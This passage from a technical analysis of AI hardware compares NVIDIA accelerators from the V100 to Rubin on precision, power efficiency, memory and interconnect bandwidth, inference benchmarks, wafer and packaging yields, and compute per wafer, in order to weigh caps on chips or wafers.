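An 8-bit number takes half as many wires and half as much register space as a 16-bit one, so the same data paths can deliver twice as many numbers per cycle. Multipliers shrink even more, because their area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, but the rest of the circuit, especially the data paths and the adders that collect the results at higher precision, keeps the gain close to a doubling. In the B200, each block does 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 and 16,384 at 4. At 6 bits it does no more than at 8, so in this design only a full halving raises throughput. Such a halving increases advertised speeds but not TPP. Tom's Hardware reported the B200's launch figure of 20 petaFLOP/s against 4 for the H100, a fivefold gain made up of a factor of 2.5 at equal precision and a doubling from using 4 bits instead of 8. Rubin depends most on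 short numbers, since its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the B200's and its 16-bit speed only 1.6 times.

### How much of the gain was bought with power

Electrical power doesn't appear in the identity, but it limits how fast the clock can run and how many circuits can work at once. Each new generation has drawn more power. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in power gives the improvement in speed per watt.

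| Accelerator | Maximum power (watts) | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per watt | Speed, relative to previous generation | Power, relative to previous generation | Speed per watt, relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 0.42 | – | – | – |
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Rubin, at 1,800 W | 1,800 | 2.22 | 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
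| Rubin, at 2,300 W | 2,300 | 1.74 | 1.6 | 1.92 | 0.83 |

If Rubin is rated at 1,800 watts, its 32-fold gain in speed over the V100 comes from 6 times the power and 5.3 times the speed per watt. Power accounts for a larger share of the recent gain. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100, with 2.6 times the power but only 1.6 times the speed per watt. If Rubin's rating is instead 2,300 watts, its 16-bit speed per watt is lower than the B200's.

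Rubin looks much better on TPP per watt. The B200 has 33, and Rubin has 78 at its lower power rating or 61 at its higher one. Efficiency is still improving quickly for a company that can train or run its models at 4 or 8 bits.

The energy efficiency of NVIDIA's flagships improved by 28% a year from the V100 to the H100, and by 20% a year from the V100 to Rubin at 1,800 watts. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a faster rate. One likely reason is that Rahman tracks the most efficient hardware, including Meta's MTIA at up to 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt, while NVIDIA builds its top modules for speed. A trend that starts before 2017 would also include the arrival of Tensor Cores, with which the V100 did about six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the P100 at the same 300 watts.

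Speed per watt also depends on how fast the maker chooses to clock a chip. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises roughly with the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so the last gains in speed add the most power. NVIDIA suggested that a V100 held to 50–60% of its power limit might still deliver 75–85% of its full performance.

The H100 shows the same trade-off. By NVIDIA's ratings, the 350-watt card reaches 76% of the 700-watt module's speed, with fewer active blocks and a slower clock. The card does 2.16 teraFLOP/s per watt, slightly more than the B200 achieves two years later at its full 1,200 watts. Efficiency therefore seems to improve slowly partly because NVIDIA chooses to run its newer chips harder. NVIDIA expects its data-centre software for Rubin to let operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget by running them at more efficient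 settings.

### More output from the same silicon, or more silicon

How each factor affects a production cap depends on whether it gets more compute from a given area of silicon or only puts more silicon into one accelerator. Blocks per die and operations per block appear together here because NVIDIA can trade one for the other.

| Factor | V100 to Rubin, 16-bit | V100 to Rubin, TPP | H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | Effect |
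|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | 2 | More silicon per accelerator |
| Arithmetic per die per cycle | 11.2 | 22.4 | 1.7 | More output from the same area |
| Clock speed | 1.42 | 1.56 | 1.19 | More output from the same area |
| Total | 32 | 70 | 4.0 | |

In the TPP column, arithmetic per cycle is weighted by the number of bits.

The additional blocks per die came from higher density. Die area stayed within 2% from the V100 to the H100, and the reticle limit has kept it close to that since. If NVIDIA had made room for the blocks by enlarging the die, they would count with the second die as a gain from more silicon area.

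A unit cap would allow all five doublings of 16-bit speed. A wafer cap would allow the four that did not come from adding a second die, provided that each wafer kept yielding the same number of good dies. Those four depended partly on more electricity per die, which neither cap limits. A Rubin package has a power budget of 1,800 watts, or 900 watts per die, which is three times that of a V100.

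## Usable compute: memory and interconnect bandwidth

Real workloads often fall short of peak FLOP/s because an accelerator's arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data from memory or another accelerator. Usable compute, the part of the peak a workload achieves, therefore depends on bandwidth (the number of bytes an accelerator can move per second) as well as on arithmetic. If bandwidth had grown much more slowly than peak speed, a cap on chips would loosen more slowly in practice than the growth in peak speed suggests.

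### The roofline model

The usual tool for estimating usable compute is the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare types of hardware. It starts from a workload's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the workload performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying the intensity by the memory bandwidth gives the fastest rate at which memory can keep the arithmetic units supplied. The chip can't exceed that rate, and it can't exceed its peak either:

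attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The two limits are equal at an intensity of peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or 295 operations per byte. Workloads with a lower intensity are bandwidth-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed them up, while those with a higher intensity are compute-bound.

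Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 trillion. Reading both matrices at 16 bits per number and writing the result moves 403 megabytes if the chip fetches each number only once, or one byte for every 2,731 operations. An H100 needs 1.11 milliseconds for the arithmetic and only 0.12 milliseconds to move the data, which it can do at the same time, so the work is compute-bound. A Rubin needs 0.27 milliseconds for the arithmetic.

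To generate text, a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. With a single user, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. An H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it produces 48 tokens per second. A Rubin produces about 274.

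| Workload | Operations per byte | H100 (teraFLOP/s attained) | Rubin (teraFLOP/s attained) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 2,731 | 989 (100% of peak) | 4,000 (100%) | 4.0× |
| Token generation for one user, 8-bit | 2 | 6.7 (0.34%) | 38.4 (0.22%) | 5.7× |

The H100 and Rubin both leave more than 99% of their arithmetic capacity unused when they generate tokens for one user. Rubin's gain over the H100 is larger here than for the matrix multiplication, because memory bandwidth grew more than 16-bit speed did, but smaller than the 8.8-fold gain in peak 8-bit speed.

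Companies serve users in batches. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch, so arithmetic intensity rises with the number of users. Counting only weight reads, an H100 becomes compute-bound at about 295 users and a Rubin at about 456.

Batching does not help with the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results for the text processed so far. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip reads all of it for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, needs a cache of 42.9 gigabytes at 16 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which can't hold both that cache and 70 gigabytes of weights.

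Processing the user's prompt, however, is compute-bound, because the model handles all its tokens in parallel. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through both stages for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200s. (GB200 and GB300 are NVIDIA's names for the B200 and B300 in its 72-GPU racks.) If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the arithmetic for the prompts takes about 0.1 seconds and the memory traffic for the replies about 0.9 seconds. Operators can overlap the two stages by starting on the next prompts while the rack is still generating the current replies. In this calculation, memory remains the bottleneck up to about 870 users per rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at 130 users.

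### Bandwidth from V100 to Rubin

| Accelerator | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak 16-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth | Peak 8-bit operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.90 | 300 | 139 | – |
| A100 | 1.56 | 600 | 201 | 401 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 | 591 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 313 | 625 |
| Rubin, lower figures | 19.2 | 3,000 | 208 | 911 |
| Rubin, higher figures | 22 | 3,600 | 182 | 795 |

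Link bandwidth is the speed of NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators. NVIDIA adds the traffic in both directions. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* counts only one direction, so it lists 900 GB/s for the GB200, half of NVIDIA's figure. The A100 in the table is the original 40 GB version. The later 80 GB version has 2.04 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which lowers the ratios to 153 and 306.

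NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin with 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3 TB/s of link bandwidth, while July 2026 reports on the architecture give 22 and 3.6. It isn't clear why they differ. Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4, each with 2,048 data connections, so each connection must carry 10.7 gigabits per second to reach 22 TB/s, but only 9.4 to reach 19.2. NVIDIA may have settled for a speed that memory makers can deliver in volume. That would explain the lower memory figure but not the lower link figure, which doesn't depend on HBM. The worked examples use the lower figures.

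### Does memory lag behind arithmetic?

Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic and memory the memory wall. Patel and Singh regard memory as the decisive constraint on hardware for language models. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by a venture capital firm, makes the common claim that peak compute grew about 60,000-fold over two decades while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold, and that the gap widens with every generation.

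At 16 bits, arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth until the H100. From the V100 to the H100, speed grew 51% a year and bandwidth 30%, so the ratio of peak speed to bandwidth more than doubled, from 139 to 295. The ratio then rose 6% with the B200 and fell by at least a third with Rubin. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew 55% a year (60% using the higher figure for Rubin's bandwidth), while 16-bit speed grew 42%.

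The ratio stopped rising because NVIDIA added memory stacks and the stacks became faster. The H100's five active stacks deliver about 0.67 TB/s each, and the B200's eight deliver 1 TB/s each. Rubin still has eight, but they are HBM4, which has twice as many data connections per stack as its predecessor, and each delivers 2.4 TB/s or more.

Wing supports its claim by comparing a 56-fold rise in low-precision compute from the A100 to Rubin with an 11-fold rise in bandwidth. The 56 matches Rubin's 4-bit speed divided by the A100's 8-bit speed (35,000 ÷ 624), so a factor of two comes from using numbers half as long. The same bandwidth can also deliver twice as many of these shorter numbers. At 16 bits on both chips, speed rose 13-fold, only slightly more than bandwidth.

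The claim is better supported at 8 bits, where Rubin has between 27% and 46% more operations per byte of bandwidth than the B200. A developer who works at 8 bits or fewer will find it harder to use all of a Rubin's compute than all of a B200's.

Chips already in use show no general shortage of bandwidth relative to compute either. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and their total computing capacity by a factor of 3.4.

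The links between accelerators have fallen further behind computing speed than memory has. Their bandwidth rose 10- to 12-fold from the V100 to Rubin, or about 30% a year, while 16-bit speed rose 32-fold. An H100 can do 2,200 8-bit operations for every byte its links can carry, and a Rubin can do at least 4,900. NVIDIA partly made up for this by connecting more accelerators to each other at full link speed, 72 in a Blackwell or Rubin rack against eight in a typical H100 server. Data leaving that group crosses a much slower network. SemiAnalysis lists the B300's network connection at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of what NVLink carries in one direction.

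### Utilisation in large training runs

Developers usually report training efficiency as model FLOP/s utilisation, which is the operations per second that the training calculation strictly requires, divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. In 2024, Meta reported 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a later stage with much longer texts. In 2022, Google reported 46% for PaLM on TPUs and estimated about 21% for GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained earlier on V100s.

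Taken at face value, those figures mean that a V100 contributed about 27 teraFLOP/s to training GPT-3 and an H100 about 400 to training Llama. Usable speed rose 15-fold while peak speed rose 7.9-fold. Much of the difference probably came from better training software, and two runs by different companies are weak evidence of a trend. But the figures don't suggest that faster chips have become harder to use for training.

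Reaching a chip's peak speed is harder with shorter number formats. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits in 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. The company reported 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion weights active per token and 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. Assuming the usual six operations per active weight per token, each chip averaged about 340 teraFLOP/s, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak.

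Utilisation affects the growth of usable compute only if it changes, because a constant 40% applies equally to the old chip and the new one. If Rubin reached 30% utilisation in a run where the H100 reached 41%, usable 16-bit speed would have grown 31% a year since 2022 instead of 42%.

The first results for Rubin come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance. This is NVIDIA's own best case, but it is plausible because a doubling lies between Rubin's gains in peak speed over the B200 at 16 and at 8 bits.

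### When usable compute grows faster than the peak

Peak speed is a rough guide to progress. It sometimes overstates progress, but for inference, the running of finished models, it can badly understate it. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates accelerators by how much inference they can do, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the index keeps the workload fixed and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

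An earlier Epoch AI model, described in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), shows how to calculate such a rating. Its constraints are a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays. The model searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among chips to find the fastest token generation possible at each cost per token.

The index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a task over many steps. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Nexithon Technologies also reports that a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the equivalent chip in an eight-GPU server.

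A simplified example shows how a tenfold gain can come from a chip whose speed and bandwidth rose about 2.5-fold. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, as Kimi K2.6's do at 4 bits, and each user's cache takes up 4 gigabytes. A group of linked accelerators holds one copy of the weights and fills its remaining memory with caches. For every token, it reads everything in its memory once.

| Group | Total memory (GB) | Left for caches (GB) | Users | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second per accelerator |
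|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 | 140 | 35 | 23.9 | 183 |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 | 940 | 235 | 22.5 | 1,306 |
| 72 GB200s | 13,392 | 12,892 | 3,223 | 23.3 | 1,925 |

Each user gets about 43 tokens per second in all three cases. But the weights fill less than 4% of the rack's memory and 78% of the H100s', which leaves room for few users on the H100s. A GB200 in the rack therefore produces 10.5 times as many tokens as an H100. The gap would be smaller for models that use only part of their weights for each token, as many large ones do, because a small group of users needs fewer of the weights. For a small model that leaves plenty of room on the H100s, the gain would be close to the 2.4-fold rise in bandwidth.

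Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data. Worldwide capacity for agentic inference grew by a factor of 4.6 over the year, while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute therefore rose by 77%. A compute cap defined by peak speed would have missed this increase.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* found no such gap. In its model, inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the same as compute, for both short and long prompts. The difference probably comes from the workload. That model processes each prompt from scratch, which takes a lot of arithmetic. An agent rereads the same growing text at every step, and most of it is already in the cache. In AgentX, a benchmark based on recorded coding sessions, the cache supplies more than 95% of the input (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). This leaves little arithmetic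 to do, so memory and interconnect bandwidth matter more.

The 77% thus applies only to agentic work, which Quilici and colleagues say now dominates commercial inference. Even so, it shows that peak figures do not always overstate progress.

### Benchmarks across generations

Measured gains also far exceed the gains in peak speed. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, ran the DeepSeek R1 model on close to 1,000 GPUs, with hardware and engineering help from NVIDIA and AMD. With both chips at 8 bits, a GB300 in a rack produced up to 65 times as many tokens as an H100. With the GB300 at 4 bits and the H100 still at 8, it produced up to 100 times as many.

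Operators trade total output against speed for each user, and these figures are the best points on that curve. Nexithon Technologies cites MLPerf results in which a Rubin rack delivered 48,929 tokens per second to 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 for each. With five requests, each received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. An old chip may be almost unable to serve a large model at high speed, so comparing it with a new chip at that speed makes the new one look enormously better.

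The benefit of the 72-GPU rack varies in the same way. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second for each user, a GB200 in a rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second the advantage nearly vanished, because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

Another test, Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf, counts how many AI agents a system can support at once, and lets participants use the same optimisations as commercial services. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The gain would be about 1.3 times if measured by peak 8-bit speed per watt of maximum chip power.

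The only such figures for Rubin come from NVIDIA. Koparkar (2026), *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports up to 30 times the GB300's agentic output per megawatt, while NVIDIA's MLPerf results in November showed a gain of more than 10 times per watt. The tests differ, and their results are threefold apart, which is a reason not to base a growth rate on either.

Some of the measured improvement comes from software and storage rather than new chips. Patel and colleagues found that better software doubled the B200's output at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while the older H200's output did not change in one common setup. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius got a bigger gain by adding storage. According to Nexithon Technologies, they ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours and kept the caches on shared solid-state drives when the GPUs' memory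 was full. The same eight chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, mainly because they no longer had to recompute text they had already processed. Limits on accelerators, wafers or peak performance would not restrict this kind of improvement.

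## Good dies per wafer: die size, defects and learning

A wafer cap limits the amount of silicon, but the number of accelerators a factory gets from each wafer can still change. Gross dies are the complete rectangles that fit on the wafer. Good dies, or perfect dies, have no defect that breaks a circuit. Sellable dies include the perfect ones and those the maker can salvage by switching off faulty blocks. For a die as large as the H100's, there can be almost twice as many sellable dies as perfect ones.

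### How many dies fit on a wafer

For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, the usual estimate is

gross dies ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which estimates how many dies the round edge cuts off. With d = 300 mm and the H100's 814 mm², the terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves about 63 dies, so the edge wastes more than a quarter of the silicon.

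The exact number also depends on the die's shape. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts and gives coefficients that make them accurate enough. If H100-sized dies are 26 mm wide and 31.3 mm tall, for example, 67 fit on a wafer in a regular grid, even with the outer 3 mm left empty, as Epoch AI assumes. Cerebras, an NVIDIA competitor whose processor takes up most of a wafer, gives 72 in *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), which seems too high. AnySilicon, a trade website with a calculator for this formula, recommends getting the final number from the factory. The calculations here use 63.

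### How defects reduce the number

A stray particle can short-circuit two wires, and a gap in a layer can break a connection. The defect density, D0, is the average number of such chip-killing defects per square centimetre. If they land independently and at random, the number on each die follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of dies with none is

yield = e^(−A × D0)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres. The H100's die measures 8.14 cm², so at a D0 of 0.10 it has 0.81 defects on average. The formula gives a yield of 44%, or 28 perfect dies out of 63. At a D0 of 0.20 the yield is 20% (12 dies), and at 0.05 it is 67% (42 dies).

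These yields are underestimates for large dies because real defects cluster. A second defect on an already broken die does no further harm, so the same number of defects ruins fewer dies when they cluster. In an example from UMBC's course notes *Economics*, 12 of 22 dies survive when the defects are spread out and 17 survive when they are clustered. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* tested a clustering model on data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Dies that passed their first test but came from a bad part of the wafer were more likely to fail early.

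Differences between wafers have the same effect. Suppose half of a factory's wafers have no defects and the other half have 0.20 defects per cm². The average is still 0.10, but all the dies on the clean wafers work and 20% of the dies on the others do, so the overall yield is 60% instead of 44%.

Better formulas therefore let the defect density vary around its average. Murphy, an engineer at Bell Labs, used a triangular distribution from zero to twice the average, which gives

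yield = ((1 − e^(−A × D0)) / (A × D0))²

The negative binomial formula uses a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on a cluster parameter α:

yield = (1 + A × D0 / α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering. Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014) describes the formula as close to Murphy's at α = 5 and practically the same as Poisson's when α is above 10. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives an α of 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors.

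| D0 (defects per cm²) | Average defects per H100-sized die | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.63 | 20% (12 dies) | 24% (15) | 30% (19) |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 44% (28) | 47% (29) | 51% (32) |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 67% (42) | 68% (43) | 69% (43) |

The choice of formula hardly matters at a D0 of 0.05, but at 0.20 the negative binomial gives 50% more good dies than Poisson.

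All of these figures are averages. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), which uses the negative binomial formula, treats the number of working chips that a budget buys as random. Even without clustering, if a wafer is expected to have 28 perfect dies, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 4. An inspector would need results from many wafers to know a factory's yield.

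Smaller dies waste less silicon. If the H100's die were half as large, at 407 mm², about 140 would fit on a wafer. At a D0 of 0.10, the Poisson yield would be 67% instead of 44%, so about 93 would be perfect. Their total area would be about 1.7 times that of the 28 perfect full-size dies, with a factor of 1.5 from the higher yield and 1.1 from the smaller loss at the wafer's edge.

NVIDIA can still afford dies near the reticle limit, because it doesn't need them to be perfect.

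### Selling dies with faulty blocks

The H100 has 144 blocks arranged in 72 pairs, and NVIDIA's main version uses 66 pairs. If NVIDIA switches off blocks in pairs, it can sell a die as that version with defects in up to six pairs. At a D0 of 0.10, fewer than one die in 40,000 would have more than six defects, assuming a Poisson distribution. Dies with more damage may still suit the card version, which uses only 57 pairs.

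The dies that NVIDIA can't sell are therefore mostly those with a defect outside the blocks. According to Cerebras, caches, memory controllers and internal connections may take up as much as half of a large chip, though designers can build some fault tolerance into these as well. If f is the share of the die's area in which a defect is survivable, the Poisson formula becomes

sellable share ≈ e^(−(1 − f) × A × D0)

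NVIDIA does not publish f. The table shows the number of sellable dies per wafer for three possible values.

| D0 (defects per cm²) | No salvage | Half the area tolerates defects | 80% of the area tolerates defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 | 28 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 42 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 51 | 58 |

At a D0 of 0.10, salvage raises the yield from 44% to between 67% and 85%. Epoch AI assumes typical yields of 50–85% at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. Those are estimates too, because neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose their actual yields. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) models yield in more detail, calculating it for each core with the negative binomial formula and then simulating how much spare cores help.

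Salvage also weakens the case for smaller dies. If 50% to 80% of the die's area tolerates defects, halving the die would produce 1.2 to 1.4 times as much sellable silicon, compared with 1.7 times if only perfect dies could be sold.

The drawback of salvage is that even a perfect H100 die has 12 of its 144 blocks switched off, because every unit of the product has the same specification. A wafer of 63 dies therefore has 756 blocks switched off, but at a D0 of 0.10 it has only about 51 defects. Most of the unused blocks probably work, though some may be too slow or use too much power. NVIDIA could sell a version with more blocks enabled as yields improved, but using all 144 would make the chip only 9% faster.

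Some losses have nothing to do with random defects. The machines control the thickness of each layer less well near the wafer's edge, for example, and can ruin many dies there at once. Leachman accounts for such systematic losses with a second factor:

yield = systematic yield × e^(−A × D0)

A factory can separate random defects from systematic losses by treating pairs of neighbouring dies as single dies of twice the area. Suppose 60% of single H100-sized dies are perfect, and both dies are perfect in 40% of pairs. Doubling the area multiplies the yield by two thirds, so e^(−A × D0) is 0.67 and D0 is 0.05 defects per cm². The systematic yield is then 0.60 ÷ 0.67, or 90%. The split is imperfect because larger dies also lose more at the wafer's edge, and some of that loss is counted in D0.

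Leachman and Berglund surveyed factories in 2002 and 2003 and found that systematic losses were larger than random ones in eight of eleven products. The factories' processes were far older than TSMC's current ones, but the result suggests that a yield calculated from D0 alone may not match the actual yield.

### How yields improve after production begins

The defect density of a new node falls as engineers trace failures to their causes, a process called yield learning. They compare maps of failed dies with images taken during production and check whether the bad wafers passed through the same machine. Fixing the largest problem often reveals smaller ones.

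In Leachman's survey, the share of dies lost fell by an average of 4.0% to 6.5% a month, depending on the node, so it halved in roughly 10 to 17 months. The improvement then levelled off. Even on mature processes, the surveyed companies seemed unable to get losses below about 10% for a 50 mm² die.

TSMC does much better today. Cutress (2020) reported in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that N7 had a D0 of 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. At that density, random defects would ruin about 4% of 50 mm² dies. N5 was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, early in its volume production, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 the next quarter. Cutress suggests that N5 did better than N7 at the same stage partly because it made more use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. One EUV step can replace four older steps, each of which could cause defects. China's SMIC can't buy EUV machines,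 so it doesn't have this advantage.

Later nodes have followed similar curves. According to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2024), N3E, the second version of TSMC's 3 nm process, had about the same defect density in 2024 as N5 had at the same point in its life. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a 2025 TSMC chart that runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defect density fell sharply on N7, N5 and N3 as production increased, fastest on N5 and more gradually on N7. TSMC says that high volume and a wide variety of products speed up learning because they expose problems sooner. The article gives no absolute values, so the number of good dies per wafer can't be calculated from it.

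A yield percentage can mislead unless the die size is known. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked TSMC Slide Shows N3E Yields Progressing Ahead of Plan* reports yields of about 80% for N3E test chips before mass production. If those chips measured 100 mm², which is only a guess, the Poisson formula implies a D0 of 0.22 defects per cm². At that defect density, an H100-sized die would have yielded 16% without salvage.

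### How much learning adds within one generation

AI accelerators usually ship after the steepest part of the curve, because TSMC has had about two years to improve the process on other products by the time NVIDIA ships a large die in volume. Cutress expected the first N5 products to be smartphone processors in 2020, and the H100 followed two years later. N3P, the process used for Rubin, was due to enter mass production in the second half of 2024, and Rubin began shipping in 2026.

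Yields can still improve somewhat. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports that TSMC has consistently improved yields and defect density (D0), even for dies over 500 mm². It gives no figures, so any estimate of the gain needs an assumption about D0. The table shows the effect of halving D0 for an H100-sized die with no design change.

| Change in D0 | More perfect dies | More sellable dies, if half to 80% of the area tolerates defects |
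|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.10 | 126% | 18–50% |
| 0.10 to 0.05 | 50% | 8–23% |
| 0.05 to 0.025 | 23% | 4–11% |

For an accelerator launched two years into a node's life, the middle row is a reasonable guess, perhaps a generous one. If D0 halved over the product's two years on sale, the number of accelerators per wafer would grow by 4–11% a year. A company that launched a large die on a brand-new node could see considerably faster growth, but it would start with far fewer accelerators per wafer.

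The gain from reducing defects is limited because a wafer can produce at most 63 good dies of this size. At a defect density (D0) of 0.05, salvage already brings the number to between 51 and 58, so eliminating all remaining defects would add at most 23%. Moving to a new node then raises the defect density and reverses some of the gain.

Learning therefore adds little to growth over several generations. If each new node has about the same defect density as the last one at the same age, as N3E did compared with N5, each wafer yields a similar number of good dies of a given size from one accelerator generation to the next. Under a wafer cap, the number of good dies would rise by a few percent a year within a generation and fall slightly when production moved to a new node. The gains in speed per die would be much larger.

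A cap on AI wafers probably wouldn't stop yield learning, even though learning depends on volume. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI accelerators used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced-node wafers in 2025. TSMC would still learn from the many wafers of phone and computer processors it makes on the same nodes.

### Losses in packaging

A sellable die can still be lost when TSMC joins it to its memory. Epoch AI assumes that a failed assembly scraps both the processor die and the attached memory. It puts the packaging yield, the share of assemblies that succeed, at 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the version of TSMC's packaging used for the H100. The yield started lower for CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Blackwell's two-die design. A change to one of the masks, the patterned plates used in lithography, had fixed the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still models a lower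 yield for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S.

Larger packages have more parts that can fail. A Rubin has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts attached successfully 99.5% of the time, the whole package would succeed 95% of the time. For the package to succeed 98% of the time, each part would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

Testing dies before assembly prevents much larger losses. If 67% of dies were sellable and TSMC paired them without testing, only 45% of packages would contain two sellable dies. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) multiplies the yields of wafer, die, packaging and test for a conventional single-die chip, but says this doesn't work for multi-die products because their manufacturing flow is more complex. The loss from a failure depends on how many good parts are already in the package.

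According to *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* (2026), TSMC now reports yields above 98% for packages with a base layer 5.5 times the reticle limit, while Intel's competing EMIB-T yields about 90%. At a 98% yield, 100 attempts at assembling a Rubin-sized package would mean scrapping 4 processor dies and 16 memory stacks, compared with 20 dies and 80 stacks at 90%. Raising the yield from 90% to 98% would produce 9% more accelerators from the same dies, and raising it from 98% to 100% would add only another 2%.

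The whole conversion from finished wafers to accelerators is

accelerators per wafer = gross dies × sellable share × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

With 63 gross dies, a sellable share of 67–85% and a packaging yield of 98%, one wafer is enough for 41 to 52 single-die accelerators or 21 to 26 two-die ones. A cap on wafer starts would also count the few wafers that never finish production because they break or go through a wrong step.

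A company can make about 207,000 to 262,000 two-die accelerators from 10,000 finished wafers. An inspector who knew only the number of wafers could not tell whether a company that reported 207,000 accelerators had poor yields or had diverted 55,000. The inspector would also need the factory's test results and the packaging plant's records of scrapped parts.

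## Compute per wafer across generations

Compute per wafer is the combined peak speed of all the sellable dies on one wafer:

compute per wafer = sellable dies per wafer × compute per die

Compute per wafer can change differently from compute per accelerator, because a package may hold more than one die. For example, NVIDIA wanted to sell a chip called the B30A to China. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank IFP, describes it as having half the performance of a B300 at half the price, as expected if its package held one B300 die instead of two. A wafer would then produce twice as many B30As as B300s, so compute per accelerator would halve while compute per wafer stayed the same.

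### Growth at equal yields

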